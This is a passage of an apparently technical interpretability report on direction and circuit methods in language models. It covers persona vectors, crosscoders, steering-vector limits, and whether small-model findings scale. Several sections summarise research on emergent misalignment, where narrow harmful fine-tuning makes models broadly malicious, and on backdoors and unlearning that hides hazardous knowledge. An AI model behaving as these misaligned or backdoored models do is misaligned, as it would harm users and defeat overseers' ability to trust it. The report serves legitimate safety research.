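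A well-known example is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a direction associated with a model's tendency to refuse requests.

A direction describes the model's state at some layer, while a circuit identifies the parts that produced that state and those that use it. Entirely different heads could produce the same projection onto a direction at layer 12 in two fine-tuned models. The averages also reflect any other difference between the two sets of texts, such as length or style, so a direction's label needs testing.

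### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to character traits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers use one prompt to elicit a trait, such as evil, and another to elicit its opposite. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that score too low. For each prompt, they average the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies, then subtract one average from the other.

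Once they have the vector, researchers can use it to monitor fine-tuning by measuring how far training moves the activations along it:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v̂

A positive shift on the evil vector is a warning that harmful replies may have become more likely. It doesn't show that the shift caused them, because training may have changed both separately.

To find out when such vectors form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked, for example, what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. To compare checkpoints fairly, they set the steering strength to a fixed fraction of the average length of the residual vector.

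Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different rates, and humour was barely steerable even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints steered the finished assistant, which suggests that these directions persist through post-training. Steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective at the DPO stage and changed little during reinforcement learning.

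The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the early and late vectors are clearly related. But only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final one. If such different vectors can both steer a model towards the same trait, successful steering is weak evidence that a researcher has found the direction the model uses.

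The results mostly carried over to Apertus-8B, where vectors worked from the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus assistant.

### Comparing two models with one dictionary

A persona vector can only measure a trait that the researcher thought of beforehand. A crosscoder looks for differences between two models without a list of traits. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature j has one activation fⱼ for a given text but a separate direction in each model:

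ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + b_chat

If a feature's base direction has a length of zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers express this with a score that is 1 for a chat-only feature, 0.5 for an equally shared one and 0 for a base-only one:

Δⱼ = ½ [ 1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖) ]

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that many features that appear to be chat-only are artefacts of how the crosscoder is trained. The original crosscoder keeps features sparse with a penalty of fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖), which can mislead in two ways.

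The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and fⱼ is 1. With a penalty weight of 0.4, training sets each direction's length d to minimise (b − d)² + 0.4d, where b is the true contribution. The minimum is at d = b − 0.2, or at 0 if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.8 and the base direction gets 0, so Δ is 1 even though the base model has the concept.

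The crosscoder can also split one concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. With activations and lengths of 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for either one shared feature or two separate features, so it does not favour the shared one.

Minder and colleagues detect both errors by measuring how much of a chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. They compute the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations, then take the ratio β_base / β_chat. In the shrinkage example, this is (0.15/0.8) / (1/0.8) = 0.15, which is the concept's true relative size. They distinguish splitting from shrinkage by computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error.

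Their fix replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed average number of features active. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction towards zero, and splitting a concept across two features uses two of the limited active places instead of one. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most chat-only features from the original crosscoder failed the new test, while most from the fixed one passed. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

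To test whether the features also mattered for behaviour, they added sets of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the repaired crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the first few tokens of a reply, and the bottom half closed 6%. Some features responded to false statements by the user, and others to different reasons for refusing. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers of the chat template.

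Over full replies, however, the crosscoder's error contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. Minder and colleagues also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different text. A crosscoder is therefore better for finding candidates than for deciding whether training created a new concept.

Directions can be used to compare models whose attention heads don't correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one dictionary on both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then used the shared features to translate Llama's vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy into vectors for Qwen.

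### When narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is hard to explain with circuit methods because the change appears in open-ended replies to many kinds of question.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They trained a control model on harmless answers about the same subject. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and a language model judged whether the replies were misaligned and coherent.

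To find out what had changed, they ran both fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and compared the average activations of sparse autoencoder features. Harmful training had strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role play. It had weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues selected candidates by their labels and steered with them one at a time:

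| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies after harmful training | 23–27% | 21–27% |
| Misaligned replies after harmless training | 0–0.4% | 0–0.4% |
| Candidate features that caused misalignment when added | 4 of 33 | 5 of 25 |
| Misaligned replies with the strongest feature added to a control model | 24.6% | 16.3% |
| Harmful medical model, before and after strengthening a weakened feature | 22.9% → 1.7% | 20.7% → 2.5% |

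The comparison with control models makes this good evidence. Adding features chosen at random from the 200 that had increased most caused almost no misalignment. But the features that changed most were no more likely to cause misalignment than those that changed less, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The search also covered only features already in the dictionary.

The form of the training data also mattered. Vetter and colleagues retrieved web pages that strongly activated one of the Llama features and fine-tuned the model with those pages as the replies. Fewer than 2% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while 55% to 83% were incoherent. In two Gemma models, fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on such pages made up to 10.8% of replies coherent but misaligned.

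*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Removing them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning kept misalignment at 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without this step. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, only lowered misalignment to 26.6%.

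The training method can reverse a model's movement along a direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5-32B along the misalignment direction and made it broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data moved it the opposite way without broad misalignment. The behaviour changed with the movement along the direction, which supports a link between them. However, other studies have produced broad misalignment with full fine-tuning, so this result is an exception rather than a general rule about the two methods.

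### How heads write and read a direction

Researchers can split a projection onto v̂ exactly among the components that contribute to it, just as they can split a logit difference. Head h of layer l directly contributes aₗₕ · v̂. Researchers can also apply patching and the other circuit methods to behaviour that no single answer token captures by using the projection instead of the logit difference.

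Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, computed a misalignment direction for each of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards that direction. Three of the 368 heads were among the five strongest in all three versions.

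To test the heads, they replaced the outputs of each version's top five with those of the original model while it wrote replies. The percentages of misaligned replies were:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

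The heads matter for the finance and sports versions. In the medical version, more than half of the misalignment remained, so a large part of it must reach the output without passing through these heads. The test used only nine prompts, and each version came from a single training run. Changes in earlier layers also affect a head's output, so the result doesn't show that training altered these heads themselves.

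For the parts that use a direction, the best evidence on Llama 3.1 8B comes from *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025). A task vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, and adding it to the model's activations can replace worked examples in the prompt. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained such vectors directly, adjusting the vector θ to minimise −log p(y | x, θ) for a question x with correct answer y. The trained vectors, added at the last position of layer 16, gave an average accuracy of 83.5% on seven tasks, compared with about 38% for vectors taken from the model's own activations.

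If a researcher adds θ at position i, a later head that attends to its own position with weight Aᵢᵢ gains an extra term in its output:

Aᵢᵢ (OV θ)

The product OVθ leaves out rescaling and any change in the attention pattern. Yang and colleagues computed OVθ for every later head, added up the results and injected the sum in place of θ, restoring θ itself only at the final layer. This recovered much of the gain in accuracy. The equivalent test with feed-forward blocks recovered much less.

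They also estimated which heads relied most on the vector. Disabling the top 10% reduced accuracy far more than disabling random heads. Many of the top heads were just after the layer where the vector entered, and others were near the output. The top heads attended less to the first token than other heads did and more to the final positions, where the vector was.

The later layers acted on the vector almost linearly, so Yang and colleagues approximated the layers' combined effect with a matrix and split it into a rotation and a stretch. A vector added early pointed to irrelevant words until the rotation turned it towards the answer labels. If the vector was added late, it already pointed towards the labels, and the remaining layers mainly changed its length.

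Together, the two studies suggest that direction and circuit explanations can be combined by finding the direction, tracing the heads that write it, and then tracing the heads whose O and V matrices carry it to the output. Yang and colleagues' vectors give limited evidence about the last step because they were trained to produce correct answers. They show how heads can carry an added vector, but the model's own representation of a task may take a different path.

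### Does reproducing a behaviour identify its cause?

It is tempting to argue that if adding a direction reproduces a behaviour, the direction must be the cause. But many directions can have the same effect. For a small push v, the change in the output is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the activation. If another vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then

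J(v + n) = Jv

and v + n steers the model just as well as v. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many different directions can therefore produce equivalent behaviour.

A steering vector can also be far larger than any change the model makes by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested steering on prompts that contained ten worked examples of a word task, such as translating English into Spanish, with the answers shuffled among the examples. Adding a vector built from average head outputs on correct prompts restored the right answers. This vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference in activations between the correct and shuffled prompts in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model.

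They compared it with interventions of natural size at the same layer and position. A score of 1 means an intervention has the same effect as patching in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The model's own activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |

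The steering vector worked without recreating the state that the model reaches at that point on a correct prompt. In Qwen, three other non-random vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended vector. The result is limited because Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model. They also changed only the last position, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples elsewhere in the prompt. The state on a correct prompt may be spread over several positions and layers, in which case no single replacement would restore it.

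*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that large pushes may also fail because they produce activations that later layers never received in training. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line tended to move predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the curved path of the model's natural activations kept them closer to it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector's effectiveness can vary substantially with the prompt template, dataset and layer.

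Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that passes a stricter test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed the state stored inside the model without changing the text. On two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. An edit that only pushed the model towards one fixed answer could not produce this result, so the model must have used the edited state in its computation.

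For a change caused by fine-tuning, the closest equivalent is to restore only the strength of the direction. With p_before and p_after for the projections of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, the edit to the fine-tuned model is

h′ = h_after + (p_before − p_after) v̂

If removing the shift along v̂ from the trained model eliminates the new behaviour, and equally large edits along other directions don't, the shift was probably necessary for that behaviour. Adding the shift to the original model tests whether it is sufficient. Both edits are the same size as the shift that training produced.

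The vector that made the Llama base model cave largely meets the condition on size, because it was the average difference between two checkpoints. But it includes everything that training changed on average at that layer and position, so it may combine several causes. Vetter and colleagues instead chose a strength for their features that caused the most misalignment while keeping replies coherent. The features can therefore cause misalignment, but fine-tuning may have caused it in another way. In Qwen, subtracting the feature that best induced misalignment did not reliably realign the fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir's head replacements avoid the problem of size, because they inserted only values that the original model had computed on the same text.

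## Whether findings on small models hold for large ones

Nearly all the circuits described so far come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Much of the interest in them comes from a hope that the findings will carry over to far larger models. That hope combines four premises:

1. Large models use the same kinds of mechanism.
2. A small part of a large model is still enough to account for a behaviour.
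3. Finding that part stays affordable.
4. The behaviours that matter in large models also occur in small ones.

Any one of these could fail while the others hold. A 70B model might give in to a user's suggestion through the same kind of attention heads as the 8B model, but divide the work among several hundred of them. The account from the 8B model would then be right about the kind of mechanism but much less useful in practice.

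### Mechanisms that recur

The best-known early test is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), in which Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, an unreleased 70-billion-parameter model, chooses a letter on multiple-choice questions. Patching, attention pattern analysis and logit attribution all worked at that size. The researchers used them to identify a small set of heads and feed-forward blocks that act directly on the answer, including heads that attend to the correct option's letter and raise its logit.

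Lieberum and colleagues were less successful at explaining how those heads pick the right letter. On ordinary questions, they could compress the heads' queries and keys a great deal without hurting performance, and the compressed versions partly encoded an option's position in the list. When random letters replaced A to D, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. Explanations of 8B models also work less well on new inputs, so model size may not be the cause.

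Encouragingly, the same type of head appears in Llama 3 8B, although a different company trained that model on different data. Head 24 of layer 17 attends to one option and writes a vector that identifies that option.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) compares how seven models of different sizes close brackets in Python code. After a line such as "print(str(str(123", the model has to add three closing brackets. Each model's vocabulary has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so for each prompt one of these tokens is right and the other three are wrong. All seven models were always right when the line needed one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models never got four right.

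To find the parts responsible, the researchers multiplied each attention head's output by the model's output matrix and checked whether the right token scored above the three alternatives. They called a head accurate for a given number of brackets if it passed this test on at least 70% of prompts.

| | Heads in all | Accurate for one number of brackets | Accurate for two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
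| GPT-2 small | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |

The middle column of counts is weak evidence, because a head that always favours a single bracket scores 100% on the lines that need one and 0% on the rest without responding to the line. A head has to respond to its input to be accurate for two different numbers of brackets. Every model has a few heads that are accurate for two numbers, and they never make up more than 0.7% of the total.

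Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have reliable components but fail because unreliable ones outweigh them. In CodeLlama, head 0 of layer 30 was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. Multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by 1.1 to 2 improved all seven models and raised some from 0% to around 100%. So models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters show the same mixture of reliable and unreliable components.

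The trend with size is much less clear. CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code, has seven of the versatile heads, while Llama 2 of the same size has two. Training data can evidently matter as much as scale. The method measures only direct effects on the output, so it misses any earlier heads that count the open brackets.

The paper also gives neuron counts, but its totals look wrong. GPT-2 XL has 48 feed-forward blocks of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total, but the paper lists 76,800, which is 48 times the width of the residual stream. The head counts don't have this problem.

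### How much of a large model is enough

For caving, the best comparison within one family is between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. Gupta and colleagues reversed 85% of the switched answers in the 7B model by patching eight heads, but only 44% in the 14B model. Part of the difference could come from the larger model having more heads. But patching 16 of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5 14B reversed 58% of the switches, while patching the same share of heads (0.8%, or eight heads) in Llama 3.1 8B reversed 92%.

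The effect looks more spread out in the 14B model than in the 7B one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 14B assistant also gives in less often, on 8% of plain-text questions compared with 19% for the 7B assistant, so there were fewer switches to explain, and those may have been less typical.

Qwen2.5 14B is the largest model in which Gupta and colleagues report patching attention heads. They measured susceptibility to cues in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only from the models' outputs. In Tülu 3 70B, the final stage of reinforcement learning changed susceptibility by −0.001 (95% confidence interval ±0.002). They rightly say that this result tells us little about reinforcement learning at that size. The released 70B update changed the weights 45 times less than the 8B update did, so there was hardly any training to have an effect. In OLMo 2, susceptibility rose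 most at 7B, but it rose more at 32B than at 13B.

The difference between a small share and a small number also matters when a circuit is called "a small part" of a model. In the Pythia models, the share of edges in a circuit fell from about 31% to 3% as the models grew, while the number of edges rose from about 410 to 2,260. Llama 3.1 8B has 1.6 million edges, and the 405B model has about 391 million by the same counting rule. A circuit with 1% of the edges would have about 16,000 in the smaller model and 3.9 million in the larger one, which nobody could read without a great deal of automation.

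Another reason for caution is that most of the components in the brackets study raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. The final answer came from adding up many of these unselective contributions, even in models where a single head could have produced it alone. A short list of accurate heads would therefore leave out parts that the model relies on.

### The claim that larger models have clearer neurons

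Circuits in large models may have more parts, but they would be easier to study if each part were easier to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the parts are easier to read. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view, that neurons mix unrelated concepts because networks run out of room.

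His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation, which he counts separately because they often respond to different things. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

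Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of text. He calls this kind of development recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the apparent mixing.

His most detailed evidence on model size comes from InceptionV1, an image model. When researchers first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99% to 100% of them interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of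 car.

If this claim holds for language models, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B should be readable, like those of larger models, but one of them may correspond to several in a larger model. A label from the 8B model would then suggest what to look for in the larger model, but would have no exact counterpart there.

The percentages don't isolate the effect of model size. The project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now puts the figure at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model. Because the model hadn't changed, the increase must come entirely from better tools and different criteria. The remaining gap of about 20 points between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B could reflect size, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data,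 and one figure counts neurons while the other counts poles. The blog thezvi, which considers the work good but overstated, also warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as directly comparable.

Cammarata asks readers not to rely on the number, because it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. In the small samples he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

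Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still looked like mixtures to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A sympathetic commentary in Hyperdimensional imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, all of which come from Italy. This example illustrates Nanda's concern, because a clever enough reader can find a theme in almost any list. A theme found afterwards should count only if it predicts what the neuron will respond to next.

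### Testing the labels

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports that kind of test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. A second model then used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour.

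Given a description of the neuron, the second model could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom mentions whatever a specialised neuron responds to. Distinguishing between two passages on related subjects would be harder.

A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the substituted values undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The second model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that only fits old examples.

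These results are for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on every pass, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, it would have risen by 0.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6%. That is a modest effect for general text, but a small change in behaviour could still depend partly on weak activations. For example, the last stage of Tülu 3's training raised the probability of the cued answer by only about 6 percentage points on some questions.

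The companion paper also concedes that some neurons are polysemantic. Most neurons have one function or one dominant function, and the rest have a few. The figures in its abstract all come from one model with 35 billion parameters, so they don't test the claim about models with trillions.

There is now separate evidence for readable neurons at 8B. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream, not only what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2,760 of layer 28 is active on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the Gospels (the Gospel of John). The neuron adds "John" in both cases, although the subjects are otherwise unrelated.

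In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also meant roughly the same thing across most layers. Facts are still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can read how the model recalls the fact. These results suggest that a model doesn't have to be very large to be readable.

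### Readable neurons and understood circuits

Explaining how the model works takes more than a label for every neuron, because the explanation is mostly in the connections between neurons. The subject-verb agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, needed only about 200 neurons but around 100,000 connections.

Longer paths are also more likely to include a neuron without a clear label. Suppose 90% of neurons have a clear label and an explanation runs through five of them. If whether one neuron has a clear label is independent of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a path of ten, it is 35%.

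Nanda makes a related point in Hindustan Times. A neuron that detects pointed objects could have a harmful role when it is active together with an unrelated one, such as a neuron for socks. Knowing what each neuron responds to separately would not reveal this, and there are far too many combinations to check. The example is contrived, but it shows that a safety case would need some assurance that nothing important has been missed.

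A more basic gap is that Cammarata's percentages are about neurons, while caving on multiple-choice questions, the behaviour this report has followed most closely, depends on where a few attention heads attend. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues judged that individual heads were no easier to interpret than individual neurons and that both mix several roles. One of those researchers, Tom McGrath, has since co-written Goodfire's companion paper, so opinion on neurons has clearly moved. The new work gives no similar reason to change the judgement on heads.

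There is also a theoretical reason to treat neurons and the residual stream differently. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a network near its full capacity to use superposition to fit extra features into the residual stream, but not into its neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is more necessary in the residual stream. On her view, a network with spare capacity would not need to compress features. If she is right, neurons can be free of superposition while the vectors that attention heads compare and copy still contain many features in superposition. A researcher could then interpret every neuron in Llama and still need patching to find out why head 24 of layer 17 attends to option B.

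### What the analysis costs

Running a larger model takes more memory and usually more computation, but the two don't grow together, because a mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its experts but uses only a few at a time. Computation per token depends roughly on the parameters in use:

| | Parameters | Used per token | Memory for the weights at 16 bits | Computation per token, relative to Llama 3.1 8B |
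|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (dense) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (experts) | 35 billion | 3 billion | 70 GB | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | about 50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (experts) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2,000 GB | 4 |

Patching all 3,904 heads of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 would take about 15 times as much computation as the same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 800 times for the dense 405B model. The obstacle with Kimi K2 is memory, because its weights have to be split over about 25 H100 processors.

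Splitting a model over that many processors makes it much harder to record and replace values. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes the engineering the company needed to run standard interpretability methods on Kimi K2 Thinking. It contrasts that model with the one-layer model of 512 neurons that Anthropic used in 2023 to develop dictionary learning. A company with engineers can evidently do this work, but a university group with one or two processors can't, and neither can anyone outside the developer when the weights are closed.

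Attribution patching requires less computation, since the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of heads. But it gives only estimates, and mixture-of-experts routing may make them less reliable. If a router is choosing between two experts with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and a patch raises the lower score to 0.52, the model switches experts and its output may jump. An ordinary gradient treats the choice of expert as fixed, so it can't predict the jump. A researcher would have to confirm the important effects by running the actual patches.

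The length of the text may be a bigger problem than the size of the model. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length, so Llama 3.1 8B produces about 51 billion weights for 10,000 tokens of written reasoning, or 100 gigabytes at 16 bits. Models that reason at length before answering therefore take a lot of computing resources to analyse, whatever their size, and circuit studies have so far mostly looked at a single answer token.

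Learned dictionaries must first be trained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* stresses that circuits of neurons avoid this extra step. This is the main practical reason it matters whether neurons in large models are readable.

### Leaving the analysis to AI systems

People can't examine millions of neurons by hand, so researchers increasingly rely on other models to make work on large models affordable. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce developed a widely used method for describing neurons. An explainer model receives texts that activate a neuron and generates several possible descriptions. A separate model, trained to approximate human judgement, scores them, and the method keeps the best. Transluce then trained a cheaper model on the results to write good descriptions directly.

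Transluce's founders, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, co-wrote the neuron-circuit study of Llama 3.1 8B. The study's pipeline automatically attaches a description to each neuron it selects, but people still had to sort the neurons of the Dallas circuit into groups.

The labels can be wrong for explaining a circuit. The automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John because it is based on what activates the neuron, not on what the neuron adds. In a circuit, what a neuron adds is at least as important. The agents in Goodfire's companion work are meant to produce better labels, since their method traces which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.

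The processor time needed to describe every neuron still grows with the size of the model. If each neuron took one minute on one processor, Llama 3.1 8B would take about 320 days and the 405B model almost 13 years. The work is easy to divide among many processors, so a large company could afford it, though checking the descriptions would cost extra.

A model might also be able to read weights directly. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. As Hindustan Times reported, they claimed that Astra had worked out from a second model's weights that that model had been trained to play the video game Pong. They also claimed that Astra fixed a known bug in a small language model by editing its weights, raising its score on a popular mathematics test sixfold,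 and that Astra wrote the weights of a model that can play Go.

If Astra's ability to repair models holds up, it could shorten the slowest part of circuit research, but the evidence so far is thin. The models it repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks the ability probably appeared because Astra's training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. The newspaper's account mentions no independent replication. The sixfold rise in score is also hard to judge without the starting score, because a bug that breaks a model's output format can keep its score near zero yet be simple to fix.

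Editing weights successfully is also different from explaining them. The Tülu 3 checkpoints would make a good test of explanation. A researcher could give Astra the weights from before and after reinforcement learning, ask which heads account for the greater susceptibility to cues, and treat its answer as a hypothesis to test by swapping attention patterns.

### Which behaviours an 8B model can show

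Findings on a small model help only if that model shows the behaviour being studied. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows several behaviours that researchers have reported in larger models, including caving, reasoning from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and emergent misalignment.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned open-weight models with those of their base versions. The cases included backdoors, in which a hidden trigger sets off a trained behaviour, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they never mention it. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and the comparison suggested that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. In models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, most of the methods appeared to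 hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Findings about planning carry over less well. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it activates features for the second line's final word before starting that line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looked for planning in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next, and the 4B and 8B models had only the beginnings of the mechanism. On couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. Someone who studied only the 8B model could therefore underestimate how much larger models plan.

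Other behaviours can't be studied in a small model because it lacks the ability they require. If Llama 3.1 8B Instruct guesses at random on every question it can't answer, its score of 32.8% on GPQA means that it can answer only about 10% of the questions. It therefore has few correct answers on graduate-level science to abandon under pressure or withhold in a test. The skill that the MIT group attributes to Astra, diagnosing another network from its weights, is an even clearer case, because it can only be studied in a model that has it.

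Even when a small model behaves the same way as a large one, the behaviour may have a different origin. Researchers usually produce emergent misalignment or a backdoor at 8B with a short round of fine-tuning on data chosen for the purpose. In a large model, a similar behaviour could develop during long reinforcement learning that nobody designed to cause it. Researchers can use the small model to find which heads and neurons are capable of carrying the behaviour, but they would need the large model's own checkpoints to learn what produced it there, and developers of the largest models rarely publish these.
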